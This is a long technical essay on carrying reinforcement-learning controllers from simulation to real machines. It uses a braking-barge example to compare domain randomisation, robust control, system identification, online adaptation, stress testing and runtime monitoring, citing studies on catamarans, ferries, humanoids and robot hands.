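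The last row shows Zouitine and colleagues' own method, which trains a controller on one model, then searches the range for the model on which that controller does worst. It trains a second controller on that model and combines the two by acting on the most pessimistic estimate. It repeats this until the search finds nothing worse. On the barge, it would start with $k = 1$, find that $k = 1.5$ causes the hardest collision, train on that and stop. Its average lead is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of its total worst-case score came from the two versions of the hopper, and it did worse than domain randomisation on both versions of a four-legged robot. Some of the lead may also have come from its basic learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, which the version of domain randomisation in the table did not use.

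### Why a worst-case controller can be too cautious

The mathematical theory of worst-case design uses a robust Markov decision process, which has a set of possible transition rules in place of a single one. Most algorithms for solving it assume that the set is *rectangular*. This means that the worst transition for one state and action can be chosen without regard to the choice for any other. The value of a state $s$ then satisfies

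$$V(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of transition rules and $s'$ is the next state. A computer can solve this one state at a time, which is why the assumption is popular.

A real barge has the same mass everywhere, but a rectangular set includes barges that are light in one place and heavy in another. This makes no difference for a barge that only has to stop, because the worst case is a barge that is heavy throughout. Suppose instead that the barge has to move 100 m along a wharf, starting and finishing at rest, with 7,000 N of force available in either direction. It can accelerate at full force over the first 50 m and brake at full force over the last 50 m, and it will stop in the right place whatever its mass, because a heavier barge is harder to stop but also gains less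 speed.

In a rectangular set, the barge can be empty while it speeds up and 50% heavier while it brakes. It would reach 2 m/s at the halfway point and then need 75 m to stop. A controller that guards against this impossible case starts braking a real empty barge after 40 m, so the trip takes 112 seconds instead of 100.

Keeping the transition rule fixed during the trip does not by itself remove the excess caution. Zouitine and colleagues distinguish a dynamic model, in which the rule can change at every step, from a static model, in which it stays the same throughout. They point out that both models have the same solution when the set is rectangular and the controller responds only to the current state. A rule that stays the same over time can still make the barge heavier in some places than in others. Removing the excess caution requires a set that links the states together, which generally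 makes the problem much harder to solve.

Domain randomisation avoids this difficulty because each simulated barge has a single mass, but it can still make a controller cautious. *Domains as Objectives* (Ilboudo, Kobayashi and Matsubara, 2024) attributes this to requiring one controller to do well under mutually exclusive conditions. An empty barge should coast until it is 50 m away, while a full one should start braking at 75 m, so a controller that can't tell them apart has to treat both as full.

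### Randomised training for ships

Recent work on vessels usually combines randomisation with other techniques, so it is hard to tell how much randomisation contributed. The clearest comparison is from South Korea, where Han, Park and Woo (2025) trained a small simulated catamaran to reach a series of waypoints through narrow channels full of obstacles (*Robust Collision Avoidance for ASVs Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Sim2Real Methods*). During training, they varied the starting position, heading and goal, and added random errors to the distance sensor, the estimated position and heading, and the motor commands. They did not vary the vessel's mass or drag.

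They combined this with curriculum learning, in which training starts in open water and moves to a harder level once the controller succeeds in more than 90% of its last 1,000 episodes and has stopped improving. The tests used two new maps with more obstacles, winds of up to 5 m/s and currents of up to 0.2 m/s. There had been no wind or current in training. Each controller made 1,000 simulated runs on each map:

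| Controller | Success, first map | Success, second map |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum and randomisation | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| Standard training | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Curriculum only | 85.8% | 82.6% |
| Conventional controller | 79.4% | 74.0% |

Adding randomisation to the curriculum cut the failure rate from 14.2% to 5.2% on the first map and from 17.4% to 6.8% on the second. This is good evidence that training with noisy sensors and motors helped the controller handle wind and currents it had never encountered. On the tracks that the researchers plotted, the controller kept farther from obstacles, which would leave it more room to be blown sideways without hitting them. The sample of runs is large, but the paper doesn't report how much results varied between repeated training runs, so part of the difference could be due to luck in training.

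How much randomisation helped also depended on the curriculum. With randomisation alone, training had not converged on a usable controller after 70,000 episodes, and curriculum learning alone did worse than standard training. Han and colleagues say that the conventional method "consistently failed" in complex scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with its success rate of at least 74%. Their own controller still failed in about one in 19 runs on the easier map, and they have not yet tested it on water.

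In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested their controller at sea on a 17-ton vessel with two jet engines. As far as they know, nobody had previously transferred a simulation-trained controller to a vessel of this size in congested open water without further training. The controller chooses one of 18 headings every second, based on a map-like image of its surroundings and a record of recent observations. Conventional software holds the speed at 10 knots and operates the throttle and steering.

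A safety check called an action mask removes dangerous headings before the controller chooses. For each heading, the software calculates whether the vessel would hit another ship or a coastline within a short horizon, for example five control steps. If the controller gives heading $i$ the score $z_i$, it then chooses that heading with probability

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{m_i\, e^{z_i}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{z_j}}$$

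where $m_i$ is 0 for a dangerous heading and 1 for any other. The check assumes that the vessel moves off in a straight line on the new heading. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this is too simple for a vessel with a lot of momentum. A ship that turns slowly because of its cargo could therefore collide while following a heading that passed the check.

The researchers mostly randomised the ocean current. Each training episode had a new main current direction and peak strength, and the strength fluctuated between 80% and 100% of the peak, with small random disturbances on top. They also added minor errors to the sensor readings and commands. As in the Korean study, they did not describe varying the vessel's mass.

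In simulation, the complete system reached its goal in 93% of runs near a coastline and 90% in a port. The best of the three alternatives, which learned from rewards based on the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, reached it in 83% and 77%. The researchers trained three copies of each learned controller and describe ten test runs per scenario. If that means ten for each copy, the difference near the coastline is only three runs out of 30. They also removed the mask, the image and the memory one at a time and found that each contributed, and that the mask roughly halved the training needed. They did not report the same simulated test for randomisation.

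The researchers tested randomisation at sea by comparing the complete system with one trained without randomisation and one without memory. They published the vessel's tracks from two scenarios. The complete system steered smoothly to its goal. Without randomisation the vessel kept swinging from side to side, and without memory it manoeuvred erratically and collided despite the mask.

The paper gives neither the number of trials nor a success rate. The coastlines and fixed obstacles were virtual, although the system also had to respond to real ships nearby, and an operator stood ready to take over. The tracks suggest that randomised currents made the steering steadier but were not enough without memory. They can't show how often either controller would fail. The trials also did not test the barge's problem, because the vessel held a constant speed and never had to stop short of anything while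 carrying an unfamiliar load.

### What the theory promises

Chen and colleagues proved that a controller trained only on randomised simulations can come close to the best possible performance in reality. They assume that training finds the controller with the best average return over a set of simulated environments, and that one member of the set matches the real environment exactly. Over $H$ steps, the largest possible loss in return, compared with the best controller for the real environment, is proportional to $H$. If the set is finite, or infinite but smooth enough, the loss grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{H}$, so the average loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. If the set is finite and its members differ clearly from one another, the loss grows even more slowly, at most as fast as $(\log H)^3$.

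The controller achieves this by spending part of the task identifying which environment it is in, then acting appropriately for that environment. This requires memory, and the controller must avoid irreversible failures while it is learning. Chen and colleagues therefore also assume that a suitable controller can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. They show that without this assumption, the loss can be proportional to $H$, the worst possible case. A collision breaks the assumption because the controller cannot undo it. The guarantee is therefore useful for a robot arm that can push its puck again, but it does not cover a barge approaching a quay.

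The benefit of randomisation can be quantified theoretically for the linear-quadratic problem, in which the costs are smooth and the dynamics are linear. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) considers a designer who first runs $N$ experiments on the real system to estimate its parameters. The designer can then optimise the controller as if the estimate were correct, which amounts to training in a single simulation. Alternatively, the designer can choose a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true parameters, and minimise either the average cost over that region or the largest regret in it.

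With enough data, the extra cost compared with the best possible controller shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for all three methods. For the single model and for randomisation, the leading term is

$$\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(H F^{-1}\right)$$

up to a constant factor. Here $H$ is a matrix that measures how much an error in each parameter raises the cost, and $F$ measures how much each experiment reveals about the parameters. The trace, tr, adds up the contributions of the separate parameters. No method can shrink the cost at a better rate. The bound for the regret-based controller instead charges every parameter as much as the worst one. If four parameters contribute 10, 1, 1 and 1, the trace is 13 and the robust bound is 40.

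In this setting, randomisation has no advantage over a single model once the designer has plenty of data. It should help when data are scarce, because a controller designed from a single poor estimate may make the real system unstable. A controller that left even a small part of the region unstable would have an infinite average cost, so minimising the average rules it out. Fujinami and colleagues prove that the robust method can need much less data than the single model before its guarantee applies. They conjecture that randomisation falls between the two, and their numerical experiments are consistent with this, although the data requirement they prove for randomisation is the largest of the three.

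Randomisation is also easier to compute than robust control, which becomes difficult even for linear systems. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proves that one randomisation algorithm lowers the average cost over the sampled systems at every iteration without making any of them unstable. The paper leaves nonlinear systems, which include every real ship, to future work.

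### How wide should the range be?

Chen and colleagues describe the usual procedure as calibrating the simulator against the real machine, then varying the parameters around the calibrated values. In practice, engineers often set the limits of this variation by judgement. Peng and colleagues allowed each part of the arm up to four times its default mass. With the same limit and no collisions allowed, the barge would have to brake from 200 m, adding 75 seconds to every approach, including those with no cargo.

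The linear-quadratic results give a more principled rule. Fujinami and colleagues find that spreading the simulated parameters adds a term to their bound on the cost:

$$2\operatorname{tr}(V H)$$

where $V$ is the variance of the simulated parameters. Doubling the width of every range quadruples this term, and the ranges that matter most are those of the parameters to which the cost is most sensitive. They recommend the widest spread that doesn't noticeably hurt performance when data are plentiful, which is the region that the experiments have not yet ruled out. That region shrinks as data accumulate, and the cost of the spread falls with it.

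For the barge, widening the range instead slows the approach steadily, with each 0.1 added to the largest $k$ adding 5 m of braking distance and 2.5 seconds per approach. Too narrow a range results in a collision, so a cautious designer would set the upper limit by the heaviest load the barge can legally carry, or the heaviest it could physically carry if nobody checks the load. Measuring the mass can make the range much narrower. If the crew read the draught marks on the hull before each approach and these gave the mass to within 5%, the controller would need a margin of only a few metres.

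Ilboudo and colleagues describe methods that collect such measurements automatically. A cautious controller trained on the full range operates the real machine for a while, and the designer uses the data to narrow the range and train again. The designer has to repeat this for every new machine or cargo. A controller that could infer the mass from the barge's response would avoid the retraining and need the full braking distance only when the barge was heavy.

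No choice of limits for the random variation helps with an effect that the simulator leaves out. One of Batista and colleagues' catamaran controllers was trained without a rate limit, and random changes in thrust and balance did not make up for its absence.

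## Can a controller learn the real dynamics while it operates?

A barge controller trained on a range of cargoes brakes 75 m from the quay even when the barge is empty, because it doesn't know the mass. Engineers can correct the simulator with measurements taken before the machine goes into service. Alternatively, the controller can infer the dynamics during service from how the machine responds to its commands. This works only if the controller can infer them before it does something it can't undo, and if they resemble the dynamics it was trained on.

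### Correcting the simulator first

System identification means estimating a model's parameters from measurements of the real machine. Batista, Ro and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Methodology for Reducing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, did this for a litter-collecting catamaran of the same size as the one in the 2026 trials. They first measured how hard each thruster pulled at different commands. They then ran the boat at several commands until its speed settled. At a steady speed the drag equals the thrust, so each run gave one point on the drag curve. The simulator calculates the forward drag, in newtons, as

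$$D(v) = X_1 v + X_2 v^2$$

The nominal drag coefficients were $X_1 = 16.45$ and $X_2 = 2.94$, while the fitted values were 0 and 17.26. The two models predict similar drag at 1 m/s (19.4 N nominal and 17.3 N fitted). At 0.5 m/s, however, the nominal model predicts about twice as much drag as the fitted model (9.0 N against 4.3 N), and at 1.5 m/s it predicts too little (31.3 N against 38.8 N). A check at a single speed, such as 1 m/s, could easily have missed the error.

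The researchers trained four controllers, using either nominal or identified values for the drag and thrusters, with or without random changes of up to 50% in thruster force. They tested all four on water with targets 3, 6 and 9 m away. These are the averages over the three distances:

| Simulator values | Random thruster force | Time to target | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No | 7.7 s | 119.9 |
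| Nominal | Yes | 6.4 s | 105.0 |
| Identified | No | 6.4 s | 95.6 |
| Identified | Yes | 5.9 s | 91.3 |

Batista and colleagues report that identification with randomisation used 13.1% less energy and 7.4% less time than randomisation around the nominal values. They calculated energy by summing the thruster commands, not by measuring battery use. Identification alone reduced energy more than randomisation alone and saved about as much time. At 6 and 9 m, adding randomisation to identification used slightly more energy than identification alone. The paper doesn't report how many field trials each average includes or how much the results varied. The benefit of identification is therefore clearer than the benefit of adding randomisation to it.

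Fitting parameter values can't add a mechanism the model lacks, such as the catamaran's slow thruster reversal. Aljalbout and colleagues write that identification may be ineffective when a simulator's basic assumptions are wrong, for example if it treats a flexible body as rigid. Engineers can then train a neural network on the simulator's remaining errors. Some of these networks correct the state the simulator predicts, and others change the action that goes into it.

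The humanoid method ASAP changes the action. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, first trained controllers in simulation to copy human movements such as kicks and jumps. They recorded these controllers on a real robot, replayed the actions in the simulator, and trained a second network to adjust each action until the simulated robot ended up where the real one had. With this network $\pi^\Delta$ in place, the simulator's next state is

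$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^\Delta(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

For example, if the real motors are too weak for a jump that the simulated robot can manage, the network learns to weaken the simulated robot's leg movements until it can't make the jump either. The researchers then trained the original controller further in the corrected simulator and put it back on the real robot without the second network.

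The researchers compared ASAP with alternatives by treating a second simulator as reality. ASAP's advantage appeared only as errors accumulated. After a quarter of a second of replayed actions, the average position error was about 20 mm with or without ASAP. After a full second, it was 38 mm with ASAP, 68 mm with a network that corrected the predicted state, 78 mm with fitted parameters, and 81 mm with no correction.

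On the real robot the gains were smaller. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, but the movements overheated the motors and two robots broke during data collection. The researchers therefore used 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints. The average position error fell by 18% for a kick, from 61 to 50 mm, and by 30% for a basketball celebration that was not in the correction's training data, from 159 to 112 mm. In their conclusion, the researchers claim a reduction of up to 52.7% for transfer to the real robot. The robot tests compared ASAP only with the uncorrected controller, so the evidence that it beats ordinary identification comes from simulation.

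A corrected simulator describes the machine as it was on the day of the measurements, so it doesn't account for the cargo the barge will load tomorrow.

### Weighing the barge with its own engine

The barge's controller can estimate the mass by pushing. Ten seconds at 7,000 N changes the speed of an empty barge by

$$\Delta v = \frac{F\,T}{m} = \frac{7{,}000 \times 10}{175{,}000} = 0.40 \text{ m/s}$$

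The push changes the speed of a barge that is 30% heavier by only 0.31 m/s. The controller can calculate the mass ratio from the measured speed change as $k = 0.40/\Delta v$. The speed change actually depends on the ratio of thrust to mass, but the controller needs only that ratio because it determines the stopping distance.

Suppose the measured change in speed can be wrong by 0.02 m/s either way. If the instruments show 0.308 m/s, $k$ could be anything from 1.22 to 1.39, so a careful controller assumes 1.39 and starts braking 69.5 m from the quay. If it knew $k$ exactly, it would start at 65 m. If the reading were 0.02 m/s too low, the upper limit on $k$ would rise to 1.49, and the controller would gain almost nothing from the measurement.

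A longer push gives a better estimate because the same instrument error is a smaller part of a larger change. After 30 seconds the upper limit is 1.33, and braking can start at 66.4 m. But the test itself takes time. If the controller reverses for $T$ seconds and then pushes forward for $T$ seconds to regain its speed, the barge falls behind by $aT^2$ metres, where $a$ is its acceleration at full thrust. For the barge with 30% extra mass, the total delay compared with perfect knowledge is:

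| Measurement | Braking starts | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 m | 5.0 s |
| 10 s push | 69.5 m | 3.8 s |
| 30 s push | 66.4 m | 14.6 s |

The short test is barely worth running with this cargo, but with an empty barge it cuts the delay from 12.5 to 3.3 seconds. The long test isn't worth running in either case.

A controller could also estimate the barge's mass without a separate test, by timing a manoeuvre that the barge has to make anyway. At full thrust, an empty barge takes 50 seconds to reach 2 m/s from rest, and one with 30% extra mass takes 65. The recorded time could give the mass to within about 1%, and the estimate would hold as long as nobody moved any cargo afterwards.

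The timing of the test matters more than its precision. The heaviest barge must start to brake 75 m from the quay, so the controller needs to know the mass by then. The ten-second test covers about 37 m, including the return to full speed, so it must start at least 112 m out. The same push starting at 52 m would reveal the same mass, but the barge would already be heading for a 13 m overrun.

### How many observations are enough?

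Ferguson and Law use a toy case to test whether a controller can learn the dynamics while it operates. The controller has one chance to stop a point at the target. It is not given the drag $\theta_v$ or the throttle strength $\theta_a$, which can be anywhere from 1 to 10. It receives only the point's position and its own last throttle setting.

A single position gives no speed. Two positions give one speed, but nothing about how the speed changes. Each further position adds one equation:

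$$v_i - v_{i-1} = a_i\,\theta_a - v_{i-1}\,\theta_v$$

There are two unknowns, so the controller needs two such equations, which take three speeds and therefore four positions. Suppose the point moves at 4, speeds up to 5.6 at full throttle, and slows to 5.04 with the throttle shut. In the second step it loses 0.56 to drag, so the drag is 0.56/5.6 = 0.1. In the first step it gains 1.6 despite losing 0.4 to drag, so the throttle strength is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2. Two steps with the same speed and throttle would give the same equation, so the controller also has to vary its speed or throttle.

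The experimental results matched this count. Ferguson and Law used a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, and limited how many past steps it could use. With two steps, the controller often overshot. With four or more, it reached the target sooner and did so in over 95% of episodes. They believe the only explanation is that the network estimates the dynamics. They did not inspect the network to confirm this, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

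Learning to do this was expensive. Training took about ten thousand steps when the dynamics were fixed and about a million when they varied.

Ferguson and Law's model car is weaker evidence. Its controller, which also had a memory, averaged a reward of about 0.4 in the real environment, down from about 0.7 in simulation. Most of the drop came from collisions with a virtual moving obstacle, while the car avoided the boundaries for hours. They suspect that the real car responded nonlinearly to its controls, which no setting of their linear simulator could reproduce. They also did not run a controller without memory on the car, so how much the memory helped is unknown.

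### A hand that turned a block

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger test by the AI company OpenAI. The researchers trained a controller in simulation to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand to match a series of target orientations. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds over one target, or reached 50 targets. The simulator drew new masses, friction and joint damping for each episode and then held them fixed, so a controller with memory had something stable to learn.

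On the real hand, the controller with memory reached a median of 13 targets per trial over ten trials. Two versions without memory in the controller reached medians of 3.5 and 3, and often got stuck until time ran out. Four of the ten trials with memory beat the best trial without it. The versions ran at different times on a robot that often broke and needed repairs, so changes in the hand could explain some of the difference.

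Two results from simulation support the idea that memory helps by identifying the dynamics. In a simulator with no random variation, controllers learned equally well and equally fast with or without memory. In the second result, after a controller had handled a block for five seconds, whether the block was larger or smaller than average could be predicted from the controller's memory in 80% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing. This second result shows that the memory contained the information, but not that the controller used it.

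Even so, three of the ten trials with memory ended after four targets or fewer. Andrychowicz and colleagues noticed that the hand sometimes dropped a block soon after a trial began, and suggested that the controller might have estimated some property of its environment wrongly. The controller can learn about a block only while the hand is holding it, so it has to act before it has learned much.

### Half a second of walking

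Legged robots have even less time to learn. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) wanted a 12 kg four-legged robot to adapt to new ground within a fraction of a second. An earlier method needed four to eight minutes of data from the real robot, and on rocky ground an unprepared robot could fall many times while collecting it. So they also used simulation to train the ability to adapt, in two stages.

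In the first stage, the simulator told the controller about the environment. A network compressed 17 numbers, describing things such as friction, payload and motor strength, into a list $z$ of eight, and the controller learned to walk with $z$ as one of its inputs. The real robot has no such information, so in the second stage another network learned to estimate $z$ from the last half second of movements and commands. The simulator knows the right answer, so training could simply reduce the error

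$$\lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the estimate. The simulated robot walked using these estimates while they were still poor, which gave the network practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On the robot, the estimate updates ten times a second and the controller acts a hundred times a second.

The eight numbers don't have to match any physical quantity. If low friction and weak motors require the same change in gait, the network doesn't need to distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues see this as an advantage over identifying each parameter separately, and the barge's controller has the same advantage when it measures thrust relative to mass.

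With no further training, the robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles and in 70% of trials walking down steps on a hiking trail. Its training had included uneven ground but no stairs, plants or ground that sank.

Half a second would be too short for a controller to learn the barge's dynamics. In that time, full thrust changes an empty barge's speed by 0.02 m/s and that of a barge with 30% extra mass by 0.015 m/s, a difference well below the error in the speed readings. A controller can get information about the dynamics of a light robot with strong motors at every step, but it may need most of a minute for a heavy vessel with a small engine.

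### When the estimate is wrong

All these controllers learned from simulated examples how to interpret responses, so their estimates are least reliable for dynamics unlike those examples. Suppose a network was trained on mass ratios from 1 to 1.5 and is then used on a barge with $k = 2$. The formula $0.40/\Delta v$ would still give the right answer, but training never required the network to output a value above 1.5. If it estimates 1.5, the barge starts braking 75 m from the quay, needs 100 m to stop, and hits the quay at 1 m/s.

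OpenAI's robot hand shows how little protection memory may offer against such changes. A year later, the company's researchers ran the same controller on modified versions of the hand and simulator. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that the controller's median on the real hand fell from 13 targets to 2, while its median in simulation stayed at 50. The researchers attribute the drop to the modifications but don't identify which ones mattered. A controller trained on much wider ranges, which the software enlarged automatically as the controller improved, reached a median of 42 on the real hand, although it also trained for longer and at a larger scale than others in the comparison.

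An outside force can also mislead the controller. If a headwind pushes the barge with 30% extra mass away from the quay with 700 N during the ten-second reverse push, the barge slows as if it had only 18% extra mass, so the controller plans to brake at 59 m. If the wind then drops, the barge reaches the quay at 0.6 m/s. The forward half of the test would expose the error, because the wind opposes the engine there. Averaging the changes in speed from the two halves cancels the effect of a steady wind, but not that of a gust that blows during only one half.

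Testing can be dangerous. A burst of reverse thrust is harmless on an empty river but risky when another vessel is close behind, and the humanoids that broke were only collecting data. A controller that never tries unusual actions avoids this danger, but it may learn too little, as the barge's controller does if it only coasts.

### Adaptation that makes a machine unstable

Control engineers built self-adjusting controllers long before anyone trained neural networks for robots. In adaptive control, a formula continuously changes the controller's settings based on its errors. Several of these formulas have been proven to keep the system stable, but the proofs hold only if the equations describing the machine have the right form. In the 1980s, Rohrs and colleagues showed that the system can become unstable when they don't.

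Their example concerns a machine with output $y$ and control input $u$ that follows $\dot{y} = -y + 2u$, as far as the designer knows. The designer wants it to respond to a command $r$ as a reference model does, $\dot{y}_m = -3y_m + 3r$. The controller is

$$u = K_r r - K_y y$$

and the two responses match if $K_r = 1.5$ and $K_y = 1$. The controller doesn't know these values, so it adjusts its settings using the error $e = y - y_m$:

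$$\dot{K}_r = -\gamma\, e\, r, \qquad \dot{K}_y = \gamma\, e\, y$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. On the assumed machine, any positive $K_y$ is stable. The real machine has an extra lag of about 0.13 seconds that the designer left out. In the mathematics of transfer functions, the lag multiplies the response by $229/(s^2 + 30s + 229)$, and the combined system with fixed settings is stable only while

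$$31 \times 259 > 229 + 458\,K_y, \qquad \text{or} \qquad K_y < 17.0$$

This is 17 times the ideal value, which looks like a comfortable margin. But suppose that the command is constant and a small vibration keeps disturbing the output. $K_r$ stops drifting only when the average error is zero. The output is then $r + e$, so $K_y$ changes at an average rate of

$$\gamma\,\overline{e\,(r+e)} = \gamma\,\overline{e^2}$$

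where the bar denotes an average over time. This is positive for as long as the vibration lasts. $K_y$ therefore climbs slowly, with no visible problem, until it passes the limit and the machine becomes unstable. A fixed controller with $K_y = 1$ would have been fine. Engineers can prevent the drift by capping the settings or by suspending adaptation when the error is small.

The networks in the robot hand and the legged robot stay fixed after training and only the estimates change, so these robots are not vulnerable to quite the same failure. But they also have no proof of stability, even for dynamics inside their training range.

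The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller is the loss of an X-15, an American rocket plane, on 15 November 1967. The controller kept its gain, the strength of its response, as high as it could without causing sustained oscillation. It was supposed to lower the gain as the plane descended into denser air, where the control surfaces have more effect. The plane went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the plane then began to pitch rapidly up and down. The controller did not lower its gain, and the plane broke up, killing Adams.

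The accident board found that Adams had let the plane drift off its heading because of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, after an electrical disturbance had degraded the controls and added to his workload. The board did not blame the adaptive system for the original loss of control, but the system's oscillation then prevented a full recovery.

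## How can a failure be found or stopped before it does harm?

Engineers can test a controller for faults before it enters service and fit a safety device that intervenes if something goes wrong in operation. Neither helps if it relies on the same wrong model as the controller. The barge that hits the quay with 92% of its cargoes would pass every test in the simulator where its controller trained, and a safety device that used the simulator's value for the barge's mass would not prevent the collisions.

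### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a controller fails with probability $p$ on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A thousand clean approaches give an upper bound of 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean approaches, which would take a real barge 82 years at ten a day. Short field trials give much looser bounds. Batista and colleagues' catamaran hit 15 targets out of 15, but its true miss rate could still have been as high as 18%.

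The bound holds only for the conditions in the trials. A thousand safe runs of the nominal barge are no evidence that a loaded one is safe. If the test drew a random cargo for each approach, two approaches would almost certainly expose the problem, because the chance that both end safely is 0.08², or less than 1%. The trials also have to be independent. If the simulator has no noise and always starts the barge from the same place, a thousand runs are the same trial repeated.

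Even tests with a realistic mix of conditions can miss a rare one. If the barge carried a heavy load on one approach in 500, there would be a 14% chance that a thousand realistic approaches included no heavy load. So it makes sense to test unusual conditions more often than they occur in service.

### Testing until something breaks

The simplest such test changes one parameter at a time until the controller fails. The barge fails to stop before the quay if its mass rises by 4%, its reverse thrust falls by just under 4%, its engine responds one second late, or its position reading is wrong by 2 m. A designer can compare these limits with what is likely in service, which a pass rate doesn't allow. A tolerance of 4% is too small for a barge whose cargo can add 50% to its mass.

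Changes that are harmless one at a time can cause a collision together. An extra 2% of mass adds 1 m to the barge's stopping distance, a 1.5% loss of thrust adds 0.8 m, and a delay of a quarter of a second adds 0.5 m. Each change alone uses at most half of the 2 m margin. With all three, the barge needs 52.3 m to stop and touches the quay at about 0.15 m/s. Testing ten values of each of these three parameters in every combination takes 1,000 runs. The same test on the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues varied would take $10^{95}$ runs.

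All these runs still use the equations of one simulator. A second simulator with separately written code can expose a controller that depends on a quirk of the first. In their 2026 trials, Batista and colleagues tested their controller in Gazebo before putting it in the water, partly to check whether it had overfitted to the dynamics they had written for the training simulator. The controller trained without the motors' rate limit was already swinging in Gazebo, before it reached the water.

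Two simulators disagree only where their builders made different choices. If both set the barge's mass to 175,000 kg, the barge stops 2 m short in both. So when both teams relied on the same measurements or left out the same mechanism, agreement between their simulators is weak evidence that the controller will work in the real environment.

### Searching for a collision

When there are too many combinations of conditions to try, a learning program can search for the ones that cause failures. Adaptive stress testing does this with reinforcement learning. The system under test stays fixed while the program controls its surroundings, and the program gets more reward for finding a likely failure than an unlikely one. The method comes from aviation, where it contributed to the safety case for a new collision-avoidance system.

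Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, applied the method to the milliAmpere 2, a small ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim in 2022. They tested an earlier version of its navigation system. The ferry follows a fixed route and avoids other vessels only by changing speed, up to 1.2 m/s. It updates its information about the traffic every four seconds.

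Once a second, the search program chose a speed and heading for each of the other vessels, and an error to add to the ferry's estimate of where they were. Its reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a large positive number, $d$ is the distance between the vessels at the end, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the likelihood of the chosen disturbance $x$ in state $s$. The distance term lets the search learn from near misses. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in a collision, the highest total goes to the most likely sequence of events. The likelihood of a heading followed a bell curve around the vessel's original heading. On such a curve, turning two standard deviations off course for one second lowers the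 reward as much as staying one standard deviation off for four.

At first, most of the collisions the search found involved another vessel ramming the stationary ferry. The researchers did not consider this a fault in the ferry's navigation, so they redefined failure to require that the ferry was moving. They then selected the most likely failures and examined the most realistic ones by hand.

In one of these, a boat travelling roughly west turned south towards the ferry seven seconds before the collision and hit it head-on at 4.6 m/s. The ferry had kept an almost constant speed for the last ten seconds. In another, two fast boats trapped the ferry between them. The ferry tried to pass behind one, but that boat changed course and blocked it. They collided 3.6 seconds after the ferry last updated its traffic data, so its plan was based on the boat's old heading.

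In 50,000 simulated runs with a fast boat, the search caused 4,493 failures (9%). A version that could choose only the simulator's random seed, without access to its internal state, caused 4,035 (8%). That version is useful for testing commercial simulators whose workings are secret. These rates don't estimate how often the ferry would collide in service, because the search steered the other boat to cause collisions. The simulator also counted a collision whenever the ferry entered a zone that extended 22.5 m or more from the other boat's position. This zone included a safety margin beyond the size of both vessels, so some of the collisions were probably near misses.

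Vatle and colleagues acknowledge that the other boats often behaved irrationally and that the realism of the collisions is debatable, but they believe the results increase confidence in the ferry. The results show which manoeuvres are dangerous but can't provide a failure rate. Even a search that found no failures would not justify the $3/n$ bound, because its runs are neither independent nor typical of real traffic.

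The search also did not vary the ferry's mass or thrusters, so it could not have found a fault like the barge's. A similar search could vary the cargo. If heavy cargoes were rarer than light ones, it would converge on a mass just over 4% too high, at which the barge barely touches the quay, because that is the most likely collision and every collision gets the same reward, $R_E$. To find the most damaging collisions, a designer would have to make the reward depend on the speed of impact.

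### From the simulator to the quay

Only trials on the water can reveal an error that every simulator shares, and they can start where a failure does no harm. For example, the barge could approach a line of buoys in open water at 1 m/s. The simulator predicts that it will stop in 12.5 m, but with 30% extra mass it takes 16.25 m. The 3.75 m overrun damages nothing, and the ratio of the two distances reveals the error in the mass. The barge could then approach the same line at full speed, and after that the quay itself with a tug standing by.

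Each stage shows how the controller behaves only at the loads and speeds the crew try. There are also never enough trials to show that failures are very rare. The milliAmpere 2 made 400 crossings in its three weeks of public service. Even if it completed all 400 without a navigation failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 133 crossings.

### Noticing the error in time

During operation, a monitor can compare the ship's motion with the model's prediction and raise an alarm when they differ by more than the instruments' error. Suppose again that the measured change in speed can be wrong by 0.02 m/s either way. The monitor should then ignore differences of up to 0.02 m/s, and it is certain to raise the alarm only when the true difference reaches 0.04 m/s. After $t$ seconds of full reverse, the difference between the simulated barge and one with 30% extra mass is

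$$(0.0400 - 0.0308)\,t = 0.0092\,t$$

so the alarm comes at the latest 4.3 seconds after braking begins. The barge is then 43.6 m from the quay and needs 9,100 N to stop in time, while its engine can deliver 7,000 N. The monitor works perfectly, and the barge still hits the quay unless an anchor or a tug can supply the other 2,100 N. A test push farther out would trigger the same alarm while the barge still had room to stop.

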